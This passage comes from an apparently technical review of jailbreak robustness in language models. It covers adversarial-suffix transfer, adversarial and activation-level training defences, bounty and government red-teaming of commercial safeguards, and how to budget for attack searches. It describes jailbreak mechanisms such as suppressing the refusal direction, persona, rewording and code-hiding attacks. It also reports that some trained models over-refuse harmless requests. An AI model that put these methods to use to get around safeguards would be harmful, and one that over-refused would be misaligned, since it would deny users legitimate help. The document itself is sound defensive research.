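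If suffixes worked only by making the reply begin with agreement, recovery training should protect against them about as well as against prefilled openings. In Qi's experiment on HEx-PHI, recovery training cut the success rate of five-token prefills by a factor of 15 but only halved the success rate of suffixes. Suffixes must therefore do more than produce an opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues likewise found that suffixes help the attack even when the reply already begins with agreement.

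Qi's figures are overall success rates, so they don't measure how many requests a single suffix works on. The closest measurement of transfer before and after training comes from Wertheizer and colleagues, whose defence changes activations at the end of the prompt rather than later in the reply. It nearly eliminated transfer on Mistral-7B in a test of 15 existing suffixes on 29 requests. But new GCG suffixes built against the defended model worked on 40% of requests, down from 76%. The defended model also sometimes complied fluently but gave no usable content, so not all of the drop was due to refusal.

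To test directly whether the transfer comes from shallowness in tokens, researchers could build new suffixes against the same model before and after recovery training and compare their universality scores. They would also need to check whether removing one direction still disables refusal. If it does but the scores have fallen sharply, most of the transfer came from shallowness in tokens. If the scores stay high even though prefilled openings no longer work, the transfer must come from what the suffix does before the reply begins.

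## Adversarial training against universal attacks, in vision and in language models

If suffixes transfer between requests because of a shared weakness, training a model on suffixes might remove that weakness. In adversarial training, developers generate new attacks throughout training so that the attacks fit the model's current weights. Researchers first used this method against universal perturbations in image classifiers, after a simpler approach had failed.

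### Training on ten fixed perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F. They then trained it for five more passes over its data, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. A perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. After a second round, using ten perturbations made for the retrained network, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on the first.

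Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later blamed the subspace of shared curved directions, since a network can become robust to some of these directions while attackers can still use others. Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions, which would leave at least 90 uncovered in a subspace of 100. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network also overfits to the perturbations in the pool, because these don't change during training. Continuing to make new perturbations should address both problems.

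### Worst case for each image and worst case for all images

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for every image is more dangerous than one who must use the same perturbation throughout. To make this exact, write L(x + v) for the network's loss, a measure of its error, on image x with perturbation v. The first attacker can cause an average loss equal to the per-image risk:

average over x of [ max over v of L(x + v) ]

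The second can cause the universal risk:

max over v of [ average over x of L(x + v) ]

In both formulas, v can be any perturbation up to the same fixed size.

The universal risk can never exceed the per-image risk. For any fixed v, the loss on each image is at most the loss under the worst perturbation for that image. The average loss under any v, including the most damaging one, is therefore at most the per-image risk.

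Take two images and two possible perturbations, with these losses:

| | Perturbation a | Perturbation b | Worst for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

An attacker limited to one perturbation does best with a, which gives a universal risk of 0.6. If the attacker can instead use a on the first image and b on the second, the risk rises to 0.85.

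A network that withstands attacks made for each image therefore also withstands universal ones of the same size. Withstanding universal attacks doesn't guarantee the reverse. Suppose each of 100 images has only one perturbation that fools the network, a different one for each image. The best universal perturbation then works on 1% of the images, while an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each image succeeds on all of them.

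The condition about size matters in practice. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations on ImageNet typically change pixel values by up to 10, whereas a change of 2 is often enough to attack a single image. Defences against single-image attacks on ImageNet therefore train on small perturbations, and the inequality gives no guarantee against larger ones.

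### Perturbations that change with the network

Shafahi and colleagues keep one universal perturbation throughout training. At each step, they adjust the network's weights to reduce its loss on the perturbed images, then adjust the perturbation to increase that loss. Training takes about twice as long as usual. A faster version computes both adjustments at once and takes almost no longer than usual.

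The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training.

| Training | Unperturbed images | Universal attack | Strong attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| One-step attacks on each image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step attacks on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| One changing universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

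The last network almost completely withstands universal attacks and loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images, but an attacker who targets each image separately still usually succeeds. Training on seven-step attacks protects much better against such an attacker, but it takes about four times as much computation and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by six more points.

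Training against one continually changing perturbation thus improved robustness far more than training against ten fixed ones. When the network becomes robust in one direction, the perturbation can move to another, and over 80,000 training steps it can cover a large part of a shared subspace. Shafahi and colleagues also observed that universal perturbations computed against the hardened networks lost most of their visible structure, which fits this explanation.

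The method was less successful on ImageNet. For AlexNet, an older network, accuracy under universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that uses less compute reached only 28.3% accuracy under attack.

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation which changes a little at each step can keep up with the network. They instead compute fresh perturbations for each batch of training images, but make groups of images share one. With 128 images in a batch and 64 to a group, for example, they need two perturbations. If R(s) is the risk when s images share a perturbation, then

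per-image risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ universal risk.

Each step in this chain follows from the inequality above, because making two groups share a perturbation only restricts the attacker. Training with large groups therefore minimises a quantity closer to the universal risk, and it takes the same amount of computation as ordinary adversarial training. One pass over the CIFAR-10 data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for the method that precomputes a pool of perturbations.

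Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made the network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training raised that size from 14.9 to 44.1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, while accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. With ordinary adversarial training, the size was only about 5 units smaller at the same accuracy, so most of the protection didn't depend on sharing. On a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, shared adversarial training raised the size from 8.4 to 25.6, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

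A third test used a network that labels every pixel in street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The attacker tried to make the network label every photograph as if it showed one particular street. A universal perturbation needed a size of 62.5 against ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 against the shared version. The shared version was weaker against attacks on individual photographs, which needed a size of 5.9, compared with 11 against ordinary adversarial training.

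Mummadi and colleagues explain this by what each attack can do to an image. A perturbation made for one photograph can erase features already in it, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to work on photographs the attacker hasn't seen, so it can only add patterns. Training on universal perturbations therefore mostly teaches the network to withstand added patterns.

(Attacks aren't the only way to change the geometry. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that penalising curvature during training produces a network with much the same geometry as adversarial training does, as one would expect if the curvature theorem identifies the right cause.)

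Mummadi's explanation has a counterpart in language models. A suffix adds to a request without changing its words, whereas a jailbreak that rewords the request can remove the signs of harm. Training on suffixes should therefore protect less well against rewording.

### Training language models on suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024) reported the first clear success of adversarial training on language models, after simpler attempts had failed. The main obstacle was computing time, since a GCG search took about 20 minutes per request on a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and updates a few of them at each of 500 training steps, instead of starting a new search each time. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool for variety. Training lowers the probability of the harmful answer, raises the probability of a fixed refusal and includes ordinary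 conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. The run took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the most resistant open models at the time. Every other attack in the comparison was also less effective than on a similar model without R2D2. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including two in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. This fits the prediction about rewording, as does Andriushchenko and Flammarion's success against R2D2 with past-tense requests.

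The inequality from vision also applies to suffixes. If only 6% of requests have a suffix of a given length that works on them, no single suffix of that length can work on more than 6% of requests. R2D2's 5.9% doesn't establish such a limit, because it counts only the suffixes GCG found, and a better search might find more. As in vision, a model that resists universal attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks made for individual requests. Wertheizer and colleagues' defence, for example, nearly stopped existing suffixes from transferring on Mistral-7B, but new suffixes built against the defended model still often worked.

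The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a ten-point benchmark of general knowledge and conversation, slightly below the 6.5 of Mistral 7B Instruct, another chat model from the Mistral 7B family. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger problem. Researchers had been using the chat template when they tested such models for safety, but not when they tested general ability. With the template in place, as in normal use, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues checked this with 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and conclude that the model had overfitted to that style.

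*HarmBench* also compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, while robustness differed greatly between families. This suggests that resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on how developers train a model.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

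A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the model during training by shifting these vectors slightly instead of searching for tokens. The shifted vectors don't correspond to any text a user could type, but harmful shifts can be found quickly using gradients, much like changes to pixels. One such attack needed about 1/128 of the computation of an R2D2 attack, and the whole training run needed about 1/299 of the computation of R2D2's.

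They tried two versions on five models with two to seven billion parameters. CAT adds ordinary conversations to the training data, as R2D2 does. CAPO penalises departures from the original model, so it doesn't need the conversations. Both made the models much more resistant to GCG suffixes and two other attack methods, none of which appeared in training. Models trained with either version also refused far fewer harmless requests than those trained with R2D2. In the best cases, no attack succeeded, but the tests used only 40 harmful requests. An attack that works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one of every 18 tests.

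The inequality can't explain why this works, because it requires the attacker and the defender to use the same set of perturbations. Here the sets differ, since a small shift of an embedding usually doesn't reach another token's embedding, and a suffix adds tokens rather than shifting existing ones. The evidence that protection carries over from embeddings to text is therefore experimental. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why it does.

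Training on short suffixes can also protect against longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence from Fu and colleagues that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple it. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with some attacks made of real tokens, using compute comparable to CAT's.

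Latent adversarial training perturbs activations inside the network. Casper and colleagues introduced a version in 2024 that searched for any perturbation that increased the model's loss, and in some cases it helped the model forget triggers planted in its training data. A later version by Sheshadri and colleagues searches for perturbations that make a harmful reply more likely. If suffixes work by moving activations, this method trains against their effect without finding text that produces it.

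### Removing the refusal direction during training

Once researchers know which direction an attack suppresses, they can simulate the attack without searching for a perturbation. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. Each simulated attack takes little more computation than a subtraction. The direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and harmless instructions. The paper reports that models trained this way resisted a range of attacks better.

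ReFAT constrains the model's geometry more than the other methods do. Subtracting the refusal direction makes the average activation on harmful requests equal to the average on harmless ones, at the layer and token where the direction was computed. A model that still refuses must therefore use features that vary among harmful requests and cancel out in the average, or information at layers and tokens that the subtraction didn't reach. The earlier hypothetical model, with one output for weapons and another for fraud, would still refuse, because removing the average direction leaves one output active for each request.

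An out-of-date direction would be much easier to get around. Suppose training keeps removing the direction (1, 0) after the model has started to represent refusal along (0, 1). The removal then has no effect on refusal, which still depends on one direction. Recomputing the direction often makes this workaround harder, although an average over 32 instructions is only a rough estimate of the direction.

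Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, train the model so that its activations on harmful material move away from those of the original model. The method doesn't simulate an attack, and like ReFAT, it doesn't require a search for suffixes during training.

### Coupling harm and refusal

*HARC* starts from the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. It compares how three kinds of readable jailbreak affect these directions in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt, before the model replies. A persona jailbreak, which casts the model as an unrestricted character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A method that rewords the request did the reverse. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals, so the activations looked much like those on harmless prompts.

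Reworded prompts raised the model's activation along the refusal direction, but the model still complied, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest single-direction account. The measurement comes from layer 27 of 32, so a different layer may have determined the outcome. Still, the result suggests that different jailbreaks can work through different mechanisms, even if suffixes mostly share one.

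HARC's training penalises any harmful request on which either signal is weak. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target value. If m were 0.5 and a request had p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4, and training would strengthen only the refusal signal. A similar penalty applies during the first part of the reply. On harmless prompts, the penalty instead discourages positive values of either cosine.

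The paper compared HARC with several other kinds of training on four readable jailbreak methods. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. RepBend is another method that changes activations during training.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks that succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: jailbreaks that succeed | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
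|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference optimization | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

On Qwen, attacks succeeded least often against RepBend because the RepBend-trained model refused nearly everything. Circuit breakers worked well on Llama without increasing over-refusal, but had much less effect on Qwen.

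Supervised fine-tuning is the most informative comparison for HARC, because it used the same training examples. Fine-tuning alone achieved about four fifths of HARC's reduction in jailbreaks on Llama and three quarters on Qwen. HARC's main advantage over fine-tuning is a much lower rate of over-refusal. Some of that advantage may come from a separate part of HARC, a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts, which the fine-tuned models didn't have.

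After HARC, activations on persona and rewording jailbreaks moved close to those on plain harmful requests. Activations on the code jailbreak stayed near those on harmless prompts, and that jailbreak's success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The paper concludes that HARC can strengthen a harm signal the model already has but can't create one. HARC therefore leaves a gap in coverage, one of the three meanings of shallow. It worked better on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, where it cut the code jailbreak's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%.

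The comparison didn't include suffixes or attacks designed against HARC. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

### Whether training spreads refusal or moves it

If adversarial training makes a model more robust, its refusal might depend on more directions, or on one direction that is harder to suppress. Vision research suggests the first, because the perturbations that Gupta and colleagues computed for individual images no longer concentrated in a few shared directions after adversarial training.

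In language models, the direct evidence is mostly that training moves the harmfulness and refusal directions. HARC has to update its directions every 200 steps because the ones taken from the original model gradually stop fitting the model being trained. The two directions also become much more alike in the layers HARC trains. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were clearly different in the late layers before training. Afterwards, their cosine similarity rose sharply in layers 25 to 28, and the increase carried over to the layers that follow. The two signals therefore occupy fewer distinct dimensions, yet jailbreaks succeed less often, so resistance to these attacks evidently doesn't require refusal to spread across more dimensions.

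Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. The paper attributes this to the method's narrow scope, since a change confined to two directions may be easier to reverse than one that reshapes activations more widely. The narrow scope also helps preserve the model's other abilities.

The protected Mistral model that Piras and colleagues tested is the best evidence for spreading. Even after they removed the most effective set of two to seven directions, it gave harmful answers to only about a quarter of requests. However, they didn't report the same measurements for the model before its extra training, so this resistance may not all come from that training.

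ReFAT would be a better test, because it trains a model to refuse even when its current refusal direction is removed. After training, researchers could compute the refusal direction again and remove it. If that still disabled refusal, training would only have moved refusal to a new direction. If refusal ended only after several directions were removed, training would have spread it across them. Researchers would also need to check that the model remained competent at other tasks.

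Moving refusal to a new direction affects transfer differently from spreading it out. Existing suffixes may fail as soon as refusal moves, because they push activations in the old direction. A new search could then find suffixes that push in the new direction, and these might transfer just as widely. Testing a defence only on old suffixes therefore can't show whether the improvement will last.

### Which attacks are worth training on

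Suffixes are powerful attacks but not necessarily the best training material. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten kinds of jailbreak by how often they broke Llama-3-8B, then by how much each one helped defend it on its own. For the second ranking they used in-context defence, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

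| Kind of jailbreak | Success without a defence | Rank by success | Usefulness for defence (0 to 1) | Rank by usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Suppressing refusals by instruction | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The rank correlation between success and usefulness was 0.215. With only ten kinds of jailbreak, a correlation this small could easily be chance, and the true one could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The differences in usefulness are also small, with only 0.058 between first place and seventh. The results are good evidence that an attack doesn't have to succeed to be useful, but weak evidence that suffixes are poor training material. Examples in a prompt may also teach a model something different from what adversarial training teaches it.

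An attack's usefulness also depends on which other attacks the developer already has. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. An attack's Shapley value is the average benefit it adds across every order in which the developer could introduce the attacks. Suppose attack A alone gives a benefit of 0.6, B alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.7. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. B adds 0.5 or 0.1, so its value is 0.3. The two overlap heavily, perhaps because they exploit the same weakness. If suffixes for different requests all work through one mechanism, we should expect them to overlap similarly, and training on many would add little to training on a few.

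The attacks with the highest individual values don't necessarily form the best set, so Zhou and colleagues also searched directly for good combinations. On Ministral-3-8B, again with in-context defence, they scored each set mainly on robustness, with a smaller weight on avoiding over-refusal. The undefended model scored 0.196.

| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
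| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Search over combinations | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing attacks by success rate did slightly worse than chance with two attacks but much better than chance with four, when three of the four were also in the best set. A search found better sets at both sizes.

The search takes a lot of compute because each candidate set of attacks needs its own defended model and its own tests. Picking four attacks from ten by adding the most useful one at each step takes 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 trials. That is manageable when a trial only changes the prompt, but if each trial took as long as R2D2's 16-hour training run, the search would occupy the same eight processors for about 23 days. Zhou and colleagues found that after trying 150 to 200 combinations, they could instead predict the value of untested ones fairly well.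 Running that many trials makes sense only if each takes little compute or the developer wants to compare many possible budgets.

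## Red-teaming of deployed systems and what transfer means for its budget

Companies also pay people to attack the products they sell. These campaigns mostly look for universal jailbreaks, because a method that gets answers to most questions on a topic such as chemical weapons would help a criminal more than one that works on a single question. Their results are the main public evidence about current commercial systems, but those systems surround the model with other safeguards, so the results don't measure refusal training alone.

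### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard is a pair of classifiers, separate models that check the user's prompt and the reply and block harmful material. They learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which a prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

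Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The borderline method's inventor had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions. The four shared $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

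The first test found no universal jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence of the system's strength than it seems. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/T. With T = 3,000, the true rate could be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, people would have found 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average in the public demo, and they found one. The two results are therefore consistent with equally strong systems.

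*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of the safeguard. The first used two separate classifiers, and attackers learned to exploit the separation because the one that checked replies did not receive the prompt. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The third screens exchanges with a smaller classifier and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The fourth, the production system, does the first screening with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra computation because it computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations.

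A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer six or more of eight questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

| Safeguard | Model it guarded | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
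| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but a single jailbreak is too few to rank it. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest system, and every query had the same independent chance of success, the production system would still be at least this far ahead about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading prompt and reply together is stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the oldest system between 4% and 5% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the guarded models differed and the researchers changed half the questions and the reward scheme before testing the last two systems.

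The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours also depends on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues initially define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but their claim counts only jailbreaks that answer all eight. The one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop, answered at least six. The researchers also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

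### What expert testers find

Skilled testers find universal jailbreaks much faster than the bounty figures suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute, a government body, had found one in every system it had tested. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

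Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the UK AI Security Institute stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

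In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

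Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did better in a public bounty. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that roughly 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. By the same arithmetic as before, the true rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar effort. But an hour of a bounty hunter's time is hardly equivalent to an hour of a government specialist's, so total hours are a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has tested a system.

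Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a narrower claim than having found no universal jailbreak. "Critical" is a grade on a severity scale that Anthropic had recently published as an early draft.

### How much of this is refusal training

To get a harmful answer from a system guarded by classifiers, an attacker must overcome the model's refusal and also get the exchange past the classifiers. Anthropic measured both barriers by testing Claude with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Claude's own training therefore stopped 14% of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. Because many of the prompts were based on the most effective known attacks, the 14% doesn't describe how often Claude refuses ordinary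 harmful requests.

An adversarial suffix could defeat refusal on every request and still fail against such a system, because the model's answer is usually still in plain language that a classifier can recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the original system, lists GCG among the attacks that checking the output mitigates. So even if a long search finds no universal jailbreak, the model's refusal may still depend on one direction.

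Finding a universal jailbreak of the whole system doesn't establish that refusal is shallow either. The method might work on many questions because the classifiers share a blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the classifiers' robustness largely determines the system's, so they were willing to compare systems guarding different Claude models. Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that defeated the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

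Anthropic's newest models make it easier to study refusal training separately from the safeguards around a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is available only to approved users. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Refusal can evidently weaken a little in a model whose guarded version has no known critical jailbreak. People also disagree about what counts as jailbreaking a guarded system. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak and emphasised the strength of its classifiers.

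Comparing how long jailbreaks take to find across topics gives a rough idea of what refusal training contributes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's tests, Davies (2025) reports that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Extra classifiers often cover only a few dangerous topics, so the 10-minute figure is probably the better indication of how strong refusal training is by itself. Companies may also train models to refuse more firmly on biology, in which case the classifiers don't account for the whole difference. Davies also found that open-weight models, whose classifiers can be switched off by anyone who runs them, were about 15 times easier to attack.

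The production system's linear probe connects more directly to the earlier experiments on activations. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, only about 1.4% of attacks got a harmful answer past a probe that read every layer. Some of the attacks would have failed without the probe, and none was designed to fool it. Still, the result agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that signs of harm remain in a model's activations even when a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

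### Automated attackers and paid contests

Human testing is expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies are automating it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models and earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. OpenAI used about as much compute for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

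GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, so its results apply to refusal only by analogy. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the GPT-5.6 Sol version failed on 0.05% of its direct injections.

That last figure shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists the attacker that helped train it, which is a weaker result than resisting a new one. OpenAI reports that as it scaled up this training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. To learn how much of the improvement is general, a developer would have to train a second attacker from scratch against the finished model.

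Human red-teaming contests continue, but they now require more skill. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan reopened its public platform on 20 October for a prompt-injection contest, with new scenarios each week until 2 November and $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that in the first contest, in September 2024, attackers broke some models within minutes and usually broke even the best-protected ones within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then, and Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. Skilled attackers' time is therefore getting scarcer, so it matters more how developers use it.

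### How many searches to pay for

A developer has the weights of its own model, so it can run suffix searches that outsiders can't. Cross-prompt transfer affects how the developer should divide its budget between finding new suffixes and trying each one on more requests. The calculations below use assumed rates for illustration and apply to the model without its classifiers.

Suppose 10% of independent searches yield a broadly universal suffix, which is near the top of the range that Huang and colleagues found on one open model. The chance that 30 searches yield at least one is

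1 − (1 − 0.10)^30 ≈ 1 − 0.04 = 96%.

If all 30 fail, the developer can work backwards to find the highest rate that is still plausible. This is the rate q at which 30 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^30 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Thirty failed searches make a rate above about 10% unlikely, but they can't distinguish a rate of 5% from zero. Ruling out lower rates takes many more searches.

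| Share of searches that yield a universal suffix | Chance that 30 searches find one | Searches needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

*HarmBench* reported 20 minutes per search for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, 30 searches take 10 hours and 299 take about 100 hours. Searches on larger models would take longer.

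A developer can recognise a universal suffix with far fewer prompts than most benchmarks contain. Suppose a strong suffix works on 40% of requests and a typical one on 1.4%, and the developer tries each on 20 new requests. A rule that flags any suffix that succeeds at least four times would catch 98% of the strong ones and wrongly flag about one in 6,000 of the typical ones.

### Why 10,000 trials can be worth 326

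A developer who tries 100 suffixes on 100 requests each gets 10,000 results, but they contain much less information than 10,000 independent trials. A suffix that works on the first 20 requests will probably work on many of the other 80, so those results are partly predictable.

Statisticians express this with the within-suffix correlation ρ, which is 0 if knowing one result for a suffix says nothing about its other results and 1 if it determines them all. With m requests per suffix, the variance of the measured success rate is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

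1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 10,000 trials therefore give as much information as 10,000/30.7 ≈ 326 independent ones. If the measured success rate is 7%, its margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points. Treating the trials as independent would give 0.5 points.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible if a few suffixes are much stronger than the rest. Suppose a tenth of suffixes work on 50% of requests and the others on 2%, so the average success rate is 6.8%. The variance between the suffixes' success rates is then 0.0207, and the total variance of a single result is 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.0634. The correlation is the first variance divided by the second, or about 0.33.

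With the same 10,000 trials and a correlation of 0.3, using more suffixes helps a great deal.

| Suffixes | Requests per suffix | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 326 |
| 500 | 20 | 1,493 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,703 |

Testing one suffix on any number of requests gives the developer at most the equivalent of 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent trials. The first 100 requests already give 3.26.

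These figures are optimistic if the developer tests every suffix on the same 100 requests. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so results for the same request are also correlated across suffixes. Drawing different requests for each suffix would be better.

More suffixes also mean more searches, which take longer than trials. If a search takes 20 minutes and a trial 10 seconds, a search costs as much as 120 trials. The most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from using about

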